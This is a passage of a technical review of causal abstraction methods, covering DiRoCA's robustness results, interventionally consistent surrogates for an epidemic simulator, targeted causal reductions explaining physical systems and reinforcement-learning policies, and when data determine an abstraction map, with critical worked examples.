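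The table gives the Wasserstein error for the Gaussian version. Plain gradient descent is DiRoCA with ε = 0. The barycentre method fits a map between the average interventional distributions of the two levels.

| Method | SLC, clean | SLC, α = 1 | LiLUCAS, clean | LiLUCAS, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| Barycentre | 2.63 | 8.43 | 5.75 | 55.11 |
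| DiRoCA, theorem's radius (0.11) | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| DiRoCA, ε = 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
| DiRoCA, ε = 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |

Making the map robust increases its error when there is no shift. With the best radius, this clean error rises from 1.25 to 1.74 on SLC and from 5.45 to 6.81 on LiLUCAS, but the error under full corruption falls by about two thirds on both.

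The theorem's radius gives no such protection, and on SLC it does worse than every other method. A ball that small should produce nearly the same map as no ball, yet the clean error there is more than double the error without one, so the optimiser may not have converged.

Felekis and colleagues describe the best radius as the one that performs best in each setting, which apparently means the one with the lowest test error. This choice makes DiRoCA's results look somewhat better, but it doesn't explain all of its advantage under corruption, since DiRoCA beats the baselines by a wide margin at both ε = 2 and ε = 4.

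The results for the version that works with individual samples are harder to interpret because its error is the squared difference between matched rows, and the test rows at the two levels have independent noise. As in the earlier example of a map y = tx, this error favors small weights. Let the outcome have mean 3 or −3 depending on the intervention, with variance 1, and add noise of standard deviation 5 at both levels. The right map then has an error of 2 × 26 = 52, and a map that always returns 0 has an error of 9 + 26 = 35.

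The SLC results fit this pattern. Added noise should raise the error in proportion to the number of high-level variables plus the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 2 for an empty map and 4 for the natural map that drops tar. Full corruption raises the error by 299 for DiRoCA with ε = 4 and by 590 for Abs-LiNGAM. The second increase is almost twice the first, as expected if DiRoCA's weights are close to zero and Abs-LiNGAM's are close to those of the natural map.

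Shrinkage could also explain why DiRoCA seems to gain robustness on nLUCAS without losing accuracy. With independent test noise and no shift, its error is 8.98 with ε = 4, compared with 16.39 for plain gradient descent. On the noise rows used in training, DiRoCA's error is 13.48 and plain gradient descent's is 2.42. A map with small weights would produce this pattern, because it would do relatively well on unmatched rows and badly on matched ones. Felekis and colleagues instead conclude that plain gradient descent overfits, but a linear map with 18 weights has little room to overfit thousands of rows.

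### Wrong mechanisms and a wrong ω

If an estimated mechanism is wrong, its error ends up in the recovered noise, so protection against changes in the noise may also help against wrong mechanisms. To test this, Felekis and colleagues trained maps on linear models and evaluated them on data from models with sine functions. In the Gaussian version, DiRoCA's lowest error on LiLUCAS was 3.99, compared with 4.25 for the barycentre method and 5.86 for plain gradient descent. With the hyperbolic tangent in place of sine, the barycentre method had a slightly lower error than DiRoCA (3.85 against 4.08). On SLC, DiRoCA had the lowest error with both functions, this time with the theorem's radius.

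When they instead reassigned some of the interventions in ω, the sample-based version of DiRoCA had about half the error of plain gradient descent on nLUCAS (9.1 against 18.7), but the two were nearly equal on LiLUCAS (304 and 305). Corrupting ω didn't increase plain gradient descent's error on LiLUCAS, which was 310 with the original ω.

The original ω for LiLUCAS may be part of the reason. It pairs an intervention that prevents smoking and causes lung cancer with a high-level intervention that prevents lung cancer. Reassigning pairs like this one is a weak test of what happens when errors are introduced into a correct ω.

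### Coloured MNIST

The largest test uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The low-level model has 3,072 pixel values per image, and the high-level model has 64 numbers that an existing neural network computes from the image. Interventions set the digit, the colour or both, which breaks the strong correlation between them in the observational data. Only the pixels have a ball around their noise. The errors are percentages of the size of the true high-level values:

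| Method | Clean | Full corruption | Rotated 30° | Rotated 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiRoCA, best radius (20) | 20.1 | 48.2 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| DiRoCA, theorem's radius (61.69) | 69.8 | 215.0 | 101.7 | 106.4 |
| Abs-LiNGAM, noisy variant | 227.9 | 470.7 | 276.7 | 287.9 |
| Plain gradient descent | 87.6 | 22,200.7 | 1,780.9 | 3,585.9 |

The noisy variant of Abs-LiNGAM is the best baseline under full corruption. DiRoCA's error is about a tenth of that baseline's with the best radius and under half with the theorem's radius. However, a map that returned zero for every image would have an error of about 100. Under corruption, DiRoCA does worse than that with the theorem's radius and clearly better with a radius of 20. The error depends heavily on the radius, and is 60.3 at a radius of 8 and 132.9 at a radius of 40.

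The rotation results call for more caution because Felekis and colleagues shift all predictions before measuring the error, so that their mean matches the mean of the true values in the test batch. Even an empty map would then predict the average correctly, and its error score could be far below 100 if the average is large compared with the variation between images.

DiRoCA also has the lowest error on clean images, so keeping the weights small probably explains much of its advantage here. A linear map with 3,072 inputs can fit accidental patterns in the training pixels, and large weights amplify any added noise. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, addresses the same problem with much less computation. The baselines don't include it, so these results don't show whether the adversary helps more than an ordinary penalty would.

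## Fit a surrogate that responds to interventions as the simulator does

DiRoCA links an existing low-level model to an existing high-level one. Someone with a slow simulator often has only the low-level model and has to build the high-level one. The usual approach is to run the simulator many times and fit a faster surrogate to the output. Such a surrogate can reproduce those runs and still mispredict the effect of a policy.

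Suppose a simulated epidemic has an infection parameter that differs between runs but stays constant within each run. One surrogate uses the parameter's current value each day, and another always uses its first-day value. Both fit the runs equally well, because the two values always agree. Now suppose a lockdown sets the parameter to zero from day 7. The first surrogate predicts no new infections from then on, while the second predicts the same infections as without the lockdown. More runs without lockdowns can't show which surrogate is right.

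In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), Dyer, Bishop and colleagues treat the surrogate as the high-level model of an abstraction and train it on the policies people want to test.

### What is fixed and what is learned

The user supplies τ, which calculates the totals of interest, such as the unemployment rate, from the simulated individuals. The learner then has to find ω and the surrogate's parameters, ψ. It minimises

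L(ω, ψ) = average over ι of KL(τ#P(low, ι) ‖ P_ψ(high, ω(ι))),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the interventions ι come from a distribution η. The user chooses η and can give more weight to policies that are important or feasible. Training works as follows:

1. Draw an intervention from η, run the simulator under it, and apply τ to the output. Store the intervention with the result, and repeat until the budget for simulator runs is spent.
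2. Take a random batch of stored results. Adjust ω and ψ so that the surrogate, under the translated interventions, gives these results a higher probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until the loss stops falling.

The simulator can be a black box, since the method only runs it under interventions. The surrogate must have a formula for the probability of any output, because step 2 uses that formula and its gradient.

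### An epidemic on a grid

The test simulator places people on a square grid, where each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours becomes infected in the next time step with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. For α = 0.2 and two infected neighbours, this probability is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Infected people recover with probability β, and recovered people become susceptible again with probability γ. A lockdown sets α to zero for about five steps, starting at any step from 5 to 10.

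The map τ counts the people in each of the three states at every step. Dyer and colleagues try three surrogates for these counts. The first is the standard set of differential equations for this kind of epidemic, which track only the three totals and ignore who lives next to whom. The second passes the solution of these equations through a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The third is a recurrent network without the equations.

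The intervention map is a small neural network that turns α, β and γ into three parameters for the surrogate. It leaves the initial share of infected people and the lockdown date unchanged. The parameters need translating because infected people on the grid soon have mostly infected or recovered neighbours, which slows the epidemic in a way the standard equations don't capture.

Strictly speaking, τ and ω are inconsistent here. τ copies the simulator's parameters to the surrogate but ω changes them, so the two routes give different parameters. The loss therefore has to compare only the counts. In their 2023 preprint, Dyer and colleagues allow for this by letting the user restrict the error to the variables of interest.

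They train each surrogate in two ways, either on runs with random parameters and no lockdowns or on runs that add lockdowns. They call the first kind "observational" but admit this is a misnomer, since setting the parameters is also an intervention. The table gives the median squared error over five repeats, in tenths.

| Surrogate | Lockdowns in training | Error, test with lockdowns | Error, test without |
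|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | No | 22.4 | 4.36 |
| Equations only | Yes | 8.15 | 18.4 |
| Equations and network | No | 18.5 | 2.52 |
| Equations and network | Yes | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| Network only | No | 49.4 | 2.95 |
| Network only | Yes | 3.48 | 4.13 |

(These values are useful only for comparison. The preprint defines the error as a squared difference in population shares, which can't exceed 2, yet two of the values in the table do.)

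Training with lockdowns reduces the error on the lockdown test by a factor of 2.7 for the equations, 5.5 for the combination and 14 for the network alone. Without lockdowns in training, the network alone has the second-lowest error on ordinary runs but by far the highest on the lockdown test. Its flexibility does no harm once the training runs include the policies being tested.

Dyer and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary runs as minor and attribute it to overfitting by the surrogates trained only on such runs. That is plausible for the two surrogates with networks, whose errors rise by about 40%. But the error of the equations alone more than quadruples, and this surrogate has nothing to learn except ω, which must give the same translated parameters with and without a lockdown. The choice of η tilts that compromise toward lockdowns, because a lockdown can start at six different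 steps and a uniform draw from the list of interventions therefore contains one in six cases out of seven. The errors in the table are consistent with this, since an even split between runs with and without a lockdown would put the equations' error on the mixed test at 9.2 or more, and it is 8.15. A policymaker who also needs an accurate forecast without a lockdown should give that case more weight in η.

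The errors also change how a surrogate ranks policies. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. The network trained without lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best in one of five repeats and never ranked it worst. In one example, the combined surrogate predicted that a lockdown at step 7 would temporarily increase infections. After training with lockdowns, no surrogate ranked "no lockdown" best, and all of them ranked it worst in every repeat, except the equations alone, which failed to do so in two of five. Dyer and colleagues suggest using the order of the policies as a benchmark, which seems right for a surrogate meant to help people choose between them.

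The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the simulator, which is a small gain once the training runs are counted. Each surrogate run saves two thirds of the time a simulator run takes, so it takes 1,500 surrogate runs to make up for 1,000 training runs, even ignoring the time spent fitting the surrogate. A simulator that takes hours per run would presumably leave much more room for savings than the simple grid model.

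### With τ fixed, the loss is a likelihood

Let p(y | ι) be the probability that the simulator under intervention ι, followed by τ, produces the result y. Let q(y | ω(ι)) be the surrogate's probability for the same result. For one intervention, the divergence is

KL = E[log p(y | ι)] − E[log q(y | ω(ι))],

where both averages are over results from the simulator. The first term depends only on the simulator and τ. If τ is fixed, this term is a constant, and minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average of log q. So the method is maximum likelihood, applied to abstracted simulator output. This is what makes it practical, since nobody can calculate p for a complex simulator.

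Training is therefore ordinary conditional modelling, with the intervention as the input and the abstracted run as the output. Interventional consistency comes from η, which determines the runs in the training set. If the surrogate is flexible, the likelihood provides little information about ω. For example, if ω doubled all its output parameters, a network could halve them and give every result the same probability as before. The translated parameters of the network surrogate may therefore not be meaningful.

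Dyer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the two routes agree for all interventions, apart from a set that has zero probability under η. For a loss above zero, they limit how often the surrogate can be badly wrong. If the simulator has finitely many states, then for any ε > 0

P(KL ≥ ε) ≤ (average of −log q) / ε,

where P is the probability of drawing such an intervention from η. The proof uses the fact that the average of −log q is the divergence plus the entropy of the simulator's output, and that neither can be negative. The entropy makes the bound very loose. A perfect surrogate has no divergence under any intervention, but the right-hand side is still positive whenever the simulator is random.

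In the epidemic study, the best surrogate had an average −log q of about 1,990 on the test with lockdowns. The bound then ensures that at most 5% of interventions have a divergence above 39,800. For comparison, predicting 90% heads for a fair coin gives a divergence of 0.51 per toss, so the bound is too weak to offer practical assurance. Measuring the error on held-out runs separately for each kind of policy is more informative.

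Felekis and colleagues criticise assuming a fixed noise distribution, but the assumption is milder for this simulator than for two hospitals, because the simulator's noise is a stream of random numbers whose distribution changes only if somebody edits the code. The initial share of infected people, which would differ between real cities, is already on the list of interventions.

### What changes when τ is learned too

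If the learner may also change τ, the first term of the divergence is no longer constant, so maximising the likelihood is no longer equivalent to minimising the divergence. It instead favours maps that discard the variation the surrogate was supposed to predict. Take the tar chain as the simulator and cancer as its only output. A perfect surrogate has an average −log q of 0.50 under do(S = 0) and 0.69 under do(S = 1), because cancer is uncertain in both cases. If τ labels everybody as healthy, the surrogate can predict the label with certainty, and both values fall to 0.

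With continuous outputs, shrinking τ's output can lower the average of −log q without limit. If τ multiplies its output by 0.01 and the surrogate is rescaled to match, the average falls by log 100, or about 4.6, and another factor of 0.01 lowers it by the same amount again.

Restoring the first term removes the reward for shrinking, because that term changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, but merging values can still lower the loss. Merging two values of y in both models never increases the divergence, so a constant map still has the lowest possible loss, as with the empty models discussed earlier. A method that learns τ therefore needs some other way to preserve the relevant information.

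### Fix the target and learn its causes

Kekić and colleagues do this by fixing one part of τ. In targeted causal reduction, the user chooses a number Y that measures the phenomenon to explain, such as the final speed of an object, along with the formula that computes Y from the low-level variables. The method learns one or more high-level causes Z₁, Z₂ and so on, which are weighted sums of separate groups of low-level variables, and a linear formula

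Y = α₁Z₁ + α₂Z₂ + … + β + noise.

The fixed target prevents the constant solution, again because merging values can't raise the divergence. Ignoring the causes and comparing only Y is a form of merging, so the loss for the causes and Y together is at least as large as the loss for Y alone. If the causes were constant, the high-level model would predict the same distribution of Y under every intervention, so its loss would be positive whenever the interventions affect Y. As Saulus and colleagues point out, the resulting model is built around one known variable, and finding a model without such a target is a separate problem.

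The interventions shift variables rather than fixing them, so a variable's causes still influence it. A simulation of a moving object may have thousands of variables, one for each position and velocity at each time step. Fixing the velocity at step 50 would remove any effect that earlier interventions had on it. Shifts pass through the later steps and add up, so every shift in a run can affect the target. The map ω translates these shifts into a shift of each cause, again as a weighted sum. No intervention acts on Y directly, so every change in Y in the model must come from a change in its causes.

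The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with coefficients 2 and 0.5 shows how τ and ω differ. X₁ affects the target Y = X₃ only through X₂, so Y equals the single cause Z = 0.5X₂ plus noise. The weights in τ are therefore 0 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂. But adding 1 to X₁ raises X₂ by 2 and Z by 1, and adding 1 to X₂ raises Z by 0.5, so the weights in ω are 1 and 0.5. The weights in τ are nonzero only for variables that affect the target directly, while those in ω give the total effect of shifting X₁ or X₂.

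Kekić and colleagues prove that this solution is unique, apart from the scale of Z, if the low-level model is linear with Gaussian noise and the variables that define Y don't affect the others. The learner needs unperturbed runs and at least as many linearly independent combinations of shifts as there are shifted variables. For 100 shifted variables, it needs at least 100 combinations, each with enough runs to average out the noise.

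In this exact case, the mean of Y under the shifts i is its usual mean plus α(ω · i). Regressing Y on the shifts therefore also estimates αω, which gives a quick check on the learned ω. The regression does not estimate τ, which identifies the states that carry the effect to the target.

### The Gaussian loss

Kekić and colleagues approximate every mapped distribution by a Gaussian with the same means and covariances. The loss then has a formula. For a single variable with mapped variance m, high-level variance s and a difference d between the means, it is

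½[log(s/m) + m/s − 1 + d²/s].

If m = s = 1 and the means differ by d = 1, the loss is 0.5. Multiplying the variable by 10 in both models multiplies m, s and d² by 100 and leaves the loss unchanged, so shrinking a cause does not lower it.

The approximation compares only means and covariances. A cause that takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, so its loss against a standard Gaussian is zero, even though the two distributions are very different. This problem is limited for linear maps, because sums of many variables tend to be roughly Gaussian, but it becomes serious for nonlinear maps.

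With several causes, the learner needs two further penalties. One penalizes causes that share low-level variables, and the other keeps a single cause from taking all the weight. For two causes, the second, balancing penalty is 1.41 if both contribute equally and 2 if only one contributes. It also penalizes a correct answer in which one cause matters far more than the other. If the contributions were in the ratio 10 to 1, the penalty would be 1.83, so the learner could lower it by moving some of the weight to the weaker cause. Running the method first with one cause, which doesn't need the balancing penalty, shows what the total should look like.

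### A ball and four springs

On simulated linear models, the learned weights converged to the exact solution. Kekić and colleagues then tried two physical systems. In the first, a ball starts in the left of two valleys and loses speed to friction. Small random pushes to its velocity determine whether it stays there or crosses the hump once and settles on the right. The target is positive if the ball ends up on the right and negative if on the left.

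The best predictor of where the ball ends up is its position just before the end, but the learned map gives most weight to the time around the crossing. A causal explanation should emphasize that time, because a small push no longer matters once the ball has settled. Higher velocity to the right raises the predicted target, and so does a position further to the right just before the hump. The Gaussian approximation fits the final positions badly because they form two clusters, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance can put much of its probability between them, where the ball never stops. The learned model can be used to see which pushes matter, but it would give poor estimates of the probability of each outcome.

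The second system has four unequal masses connected by springs, and random pushes change their velocities in two dimensions. The target is the speed of the centre of mass along the diagonal. We know from physics that the springs don't affect the centre of mass, and that adding v to the velocity of a mass m changes the centre's velocity by mv/M, where M is the total mass. With a total mass of 10, the same push has a weight of 0.1 on a mass of 1 and 0.3 on a mass of 3.

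The method found the two directions of motion as separate causes, and the weights in ω were proportional to the masses. The learned formula was Y ≈ −0.226Z₁ + 0.220Z₂. The coefficients are nearly equal in size, as the diagonal requires, and the minus sign is arbitrary because reversing Z₁ reverses its coefficient. This is good evidence that the method recovers a linear answer when one exists. However, it needs many simulator runs under interventions, as Kekić and colleagues acknowledge.

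### Nonlinear causes of a policy's success

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* applies the approach to policies, the rules by which a trained agent chooses its actions. The low-level variables are the states, actions and rewards of an episode, and the target is the total reward. The interventions are random shifts to the actions. Very small shifts have no visible effect on the reward, and large ones change the behaviour that needs explaining, so the experiments use the size at which performance starts to fall noticeably.

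The high-level model is still linear with a single cause, but τ and ω can be nonlinear. In the robot and pendulum experiments, each is a sum of smooth bumps, with one set of bumps for each variable and time step. A user can plot the result as a heat map that shows which values, at which times, go with high or low reward. To stop the learner from exploiting the Gaussian approximation, the loss also includes the Wasserstein distance between a standard Gaussian and the cause rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

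Many nonlinear maps could fit the data, so the paper proves a uniqueness theorem for models with additive noise in which the cause has some effect on the target. If two maps τ are both exact for every possible shift, their difference must average to zero over the noise, wherever a shift moves that noise. Averaging over Gaussian noise blurs a function, and only the zero function is zero everywhere after blurring. The two maps are therefore the same, up to scale and an added constant.

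The theorem requires shifts of every size in every variable. If the shifts cover only a limited range, the difference must average to zero only within that range, and the paper conjectures that infinitely many maps then fit. The experiments also shift only the actions, while τ depends on the states as well, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the heat maps for the states are unique.

Exact solutions are also rare. The paper constructs one family of models that has them, but few real systems are likely to have this form. In these models, the target responds linearly to the part of each variable that its own causes don't explain. The learner found the known solution on ten random models from this family, each with nine low-level causes.

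For a pendulum that has to swing upright, the method found a bias in one policy. Although the task is symmetric, the policy earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. A direct comparison of average rewards confirmed this. For a second policy, ω indicated that more negative torque near the end of the episode would raise the reward. The recorded episodes explain this, since the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it through a full turn.

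The table tennis experiment used a simulated robot arm with eight pneumatic muscles. Rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when the arm swung forward too early. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls supported the findings about the ball.

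The pendulum's starting position and the ball's launch come before any action, so the policy can't have influenced them, and comparing rewards is enough to check their effect. It is less certain that the early swing lowers the reward. A difficult ball could cause both, in which case correcting the swing wouldn't help. One could test this by shifting the actions that drive that joint so that it swings later, and checking whether the reward rises for the same launches.

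## Check whether the data determine the map

A learner returns one map even when many others fit equally well. In the Gaussian example, the right weights and a wrong set of weights gave the same covariance matrix. More samples of the same kind don't help, because these maps would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Before fitting a map, it is worth working out which maps would have zero error if we knew exactly every distribution we sampled from.

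### Relabellings that leave the data unchanged

In the codebook problem, cancer rates of 0.20 and 0.50 were enough to recover both codes. Suppose the rates in both models are instead 0.3 under do(S = 0) and 0.7 under do(S = 1). Then the map that reverses both codes also has zero error. Under do(S = 0), 30% of people have cancer, so the reversed cancer code gives C′ = 1 a probability of 0.7. The reversed smoking code turns do(S = 0) into do(S′ = 1), for which the high-level model also gives 0.7. Reversing only one of the codes produces an error of 0.4, so two of the four maps fit. The same tie occurs whenever the two cancer rates sum to 1.

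The general reason is a symmetry. Let σ relabel the high-level states, and let it relabel the high-level interventions in the same way. Suppose that for every intervention j on the list, σ turns the distribution under j into the distribution under σ(j). If τ has zero error, then so does τ followed by σ, because

(σ∘τ)#P(low, ι) = σ#P(high, ω(ι)) = P(high, σ(ω(ι))).

Additional information can distinguish the two maps only if it lacks the symmetry. Suppose 30% of people smoke when nobody intervenes. Under the reversed map, 70% of people have S′ = 1, while the high-level model gives 30%. If half the population smoked, the observational data would also be symmetric, and both maps would still fit. A learner uses the share of smokers only if its list of interventions includes "do nothing".

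Using the share of smokers also works only if both laboratories study the same population. If 30% of the first laboratory's patients smoke and 70% of the second's do, the map that reverses both codes fits the observational data better.

A fixed ω breaks the tie by ruling out the relabelling of interventions, but this helps only if ω is correct. If do(S = 1) corresponds to do(S′ = 1), the smoking code can't change, and reversing the cancer code alone gives an error of 0.4.

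Near-symmetries make the correct map hard to identify from finite samples. With cancer rates of 0.3 and 0.68, the reversed map has an error of only 0.02 under each intervention. If each laboratory studies 100 people per intervention, the difference between two estimated rates has a standard error of about 0.065, so the reversed map will often appear to fit better. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, half the reversed map's error, would take over 4,000 people per intervention at each level.

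Symmetries of the low-level model can also leave the map undetermined. If exchanging two low-level variables changes none of the collected distributions, then exchanging them before applying τ gives another map with zero error. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies the related question of how far one can recode the low-level variables without destroying an abstraction. It considers deterministic models in which each high-level variable has its own block of low-level variables and every intervention sets whole blocks.

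Suppose two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each map to their own high-level variable. We can replace X₁ with a variable D that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, and the abstraction remains exact if we rewrite the mechanisms and interventions to match. But recovering X₁ now requires both D and X₂, so the two high-level variables no longer have separate blocks. The intervention do(X₁ = 0) also now sets D equal to X₂ instead of to a constant.

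Zaghw and colleagues prove that a recoding preserves the blocks of every such abstraction exactly when it recodes each block separately, apart from reordering the variables. A recoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, though it may leave others intact. So if two training runs of a network encode the same concept in one block but use different coordinates within it, the difference is harmless as long as the value map changes with the coordinates.

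### Infinitely many Gaussian maps

Discrete symmetries usually leave a short list of candidates. Gaussian data with mean zero can leave a continuum. Let T be the matrix of a linear map, with a row for each high-level variable. The map reproduces the high-level distribution if

TΣ_low Tᵀ = Σ_high.

When both covariance matrices have full rank, the solutions are exactly the matrices

T = Σ_high^(1/2) Q Σ_low^(−1/2), where QQᵀ = I.

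Every solution has this form because, if Q = Σ_high^(−1/2) T Σ_low^(1/2), the covariance equation makes QQᵀ the identity matrix. In the formula for T, the rightmost matrix rescales the low-level data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Q then projects the rescaled data onto as many perpendicular directions as there are high-level variables, and the leftmost matrix gives the resulting coordinates the right variances and correlations. Rescaled Gaussian data have the same distribution in every direction, so the data can't distinguish one Q from another.

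With ℓ low-level and h high-level variables, Q has hℓ entries and must satisfy h(h + 1)/2 equations. For 12 low-level and 2 high-level variables, that leaves 24 − 3 = 21 free dimensions.

The smallest example has two independent low-level variables, X₁ and X₂, and one high-level variable, Y, all with variance 1. The map T = (cos θ, sin θ) fits these variances for every angle θ. Suppose the right map is Y = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂. The table shows which maps still fit when we add one piece of information to the variances.

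| Added information | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| None | (cos θ, sin θ) for every θ |
| Raising X₁ by 1 raises the mean of Y by 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) |
| The same, and raising X₂ by 1 raises the mean of Y by 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| One paired sample with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 and Y = 1.4 | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) |
| X₁ and X₂ have the same exponential distribution, shifted to mean 0 | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) |
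| An expert wrongly believes that the two weights are equal | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71) |

In the exponential case, non-Gaussian noise removes the continuous ambiguity, because rotating the data now changes the shape of Y's distribution. But X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution, so exchanging them still changes nothing.

### What each kind of information adds

An intervention helps if the remaining maps predict different results for it. After the first shift in the table, the maps (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both predict that raising X₁ by 2 raises Y by 1.2, so a larger shift in X₁ cannot distinguish them. Raising X₂ by 1 can, because one map predicts that Y rises by 0.8 and the other that it falls by 0.8. With 20 low-level variables and one high-level variable, 19 shifts in independent directions typically leave two maps, and a twentieth leaves one. With 18 or fewer shifts, infinitely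 many maps usually remain.

The variance can give a poor estimate of the last weight. If raising X₁ by 1 raises the mean of Y by 0.98 ± 0.02, the weight on X₂ could be anything between −0.28 and 0.28. Shifting X₂ directly gives a much better estimate.

Paired samples constrain the weights in the same way as shifts, but with less data. One pair without measurement error gives an exact equation. The effect of a shift is a difference between means, and with a variance of 1, it takes 400 people to estimate a mean with a standard error of 0.05. In the table, a second pair with X₁ = 2, X₂ = 1 and Y = 2.0 shows which map is correct, because the map (0.8, 0.6) would give Y = 2.2. But we can't tell from pairs whether Y merges states with very different effects.

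Structural knowledge can rule out candidate maps before any data are collected. If experts know that X₂ raises Y, they can rule out the map with −0.8, and the first shift in the table is then enough to determine the map. In the last row, the expert is wrong, but observational data can't reveal the mistake because the two maps with equal weights match the variance of Y perfectly. Either shift would reveal it.

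If we know the low-level graph, the requirement that the map be an exact abstraction is itself useful structural knowledge. In the earlier four-variable model, X₁ affects X₃ with coefficient 0.6 and X₂ affects X₄ with coefficient 0.8. Even with the right groups, the covariance matrices allowed infinitely many maps. Write Y₂ = aX₃ + bX₄. By the coefficient condition of Massidda and colleagues, Y₁ must then have weights proportional to 0.6a and 0.8b. Together with the two variances and the covariance of 0.71, this gives

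a² + b² = 1 and 0.36a² + 0.64b² = 0.5,

so a² = b² = 0.5. Only four maps remain, and they differ only in signs. Observational data can't choose between them, since reversing the signs of X₁ and X₃ together leaves the low-level distribution unchanged. A single shift of X₁ and another of X₂ would determine the signs.

For larger models, a computer can do part of this check by calculating how much each matched quantity changes when each weight of the fitted map changes slightly. If some combination of small changes alters none of these quantities, the data probably don't determine the map in that direction. At (0.6, 0.8), for instance, moving the weights in the direction (−0.8, 0.6) leaves the variance of Y unchanged to first order. This calculation can't find separate solutions such as (0.6, −0.8), so we also need to run the learner from many starting points and keep every map whose error is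 close to the lowest. If these maps predict different results for a feasible intervention, that intervention is a good next experiment.

### When no exact map exists

So far, at least one map has fitted exactly. There may be no such map if the high-level variables merge states with different effects, as when a sum combined two causes whose coefficients were 1 and 2. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) discuss this problem in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* as a violation of the abstract invariance condition. The condition requires that if τ merges two low-level states, computing any group of variables from either state with the same noise setting and then applying τ gives the same high-level value. This must hold for every noise setting.

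Their main example concerns insurance. Two companies each have half of the customers and offer three plans:

| Plan | Price | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | Expensive | 50% | 50% | 90% |

If a data scientist keeps only the price category, the intervention "give everybody a cheap plan" is ambiguous, because the approval rate could be 90% or 10% depending on which cheap plan people get. If both plans count as implementations of the intervention, the best single prediction is 50%, which is off by 40 percentage points in either case.

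The condition is stricter than interventional consistency. In the insurance model, a separate noise term decides approval under each plan, so the same claim might be approved under plan 1 and denied under plan 3. Merging the two plans would violate the condition as written, but it would not increase the abstraction error, because both plans have a 90% approval rate. If only the interventional distributions need to be correct, a weaker requirement is enough: merged states must have the same distribution of effects.

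Xia and Bareinboim note that the condition is hard to verify without the true model and likely to fail whenever somebody compresses data without regard to causes. Their solution, a projected abstraction, splits a variable into a part that the high-level model keeps (here, the price category) and a part that it leaves out (which of the two cheap plans a customer has). The omitted part becomes an extra source of randomness in the mechanism for approval. Fixing a high-level variable therefore corresponds to drawing its low-level value from a distribution.

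At company 1, four out of five customers with a cheap plan have plan 1, so the approval rate among customers with a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, only one in five does, so the rate is 0.26. If everybody gets a cheap plan and each company keeps its mix of plans, the overall rate is 0.50.

The split also changes the graph. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan. When the high-level model replaces the plan with a price category, the company still affects which cheap plan a customer gets, so the high-level graph needs a direct arrow from company to approval.

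Leaving out that arrow can give a wrong answer. Suppose company 2 sells cheap plans to only 20% of its customers, with the same mixture of plans 1 and 2. Most customers with cheap plans then belong to company 1, and the observed approval rate among all customers with cheap plans is about 0.60. Someone who copied the low-level graph would find no common cause of price category and approval, and would report 0.60 as the effect of giving everybody a cheap plan. With the extra arrow, the company is a common cause, and the standard correction averages the two companies' rates with equal weight, which gives 0.50. This correction needs no interventional data.

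A high-level query is identifiable from limited data if all models with the same graph and the same data give the same answer to it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves that, for a given map, a query is identifiable across levels exactly when the usual rules identify it at the high level. It also shows that assumptions such as a graph are necessary, because observational data alone almost never determine interventional distributions. Xia and Bareinboim extend the approach to maps that violate the invariance condition and prove a graphical criterion for deciding which queries are identifiable.

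Projected answers can change when the underlying mixture changes. If a regulator banned plan 1, the approval rate for cheap plans would fall to 10%, even though the high-level model had not changed. The criterion also takes τ as given, so it determines whether the data are sufficient to answer a question about the high-level variables but doesn't help find the map that defines them.

### Theorems for discovering the high-level variables

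Several recent identifiability theorems cover the case where the learner has only low-level data and must also find the high-level variables. Some restrict the low-level graph, while others require a certain kind of data.

Saulus and colleagues restrict the graph by assuming that the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of factors, and they prove four results.

The first is that the factors form a uniform transformation of the low-level model if they have no noise of their own. This holds for an unusual kind of high-level intervention, in which setting a low-level variable to a constant changes the function that computes a factor instead of fixing the factor's value. A low-level variable can therefore belong to several factors, whereas the groups of low-level variables in an exact linear abstraction can't overlap if high-level interventions fix values.

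The second result concerns which variables feed into which factor. It builds on a 2022 theorem by Lopez and colleagues that observational data determine the low-level graph if there are no hidden common causes, the independencies in the data match the graph, and every factor has at least two inputs. Saulus and colleagues also assume that every factor has anchors, meaning one low-level variable that feeds only that factor and one that depends only on that factor. The factors are then unique apart from their order.

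For example, suppose the low-level graph has these arrows:

- from X₁ to X₄ and X₆
- from X₂ to X₅ and X₆
- from X₃ to X₄, X₅ and X₆

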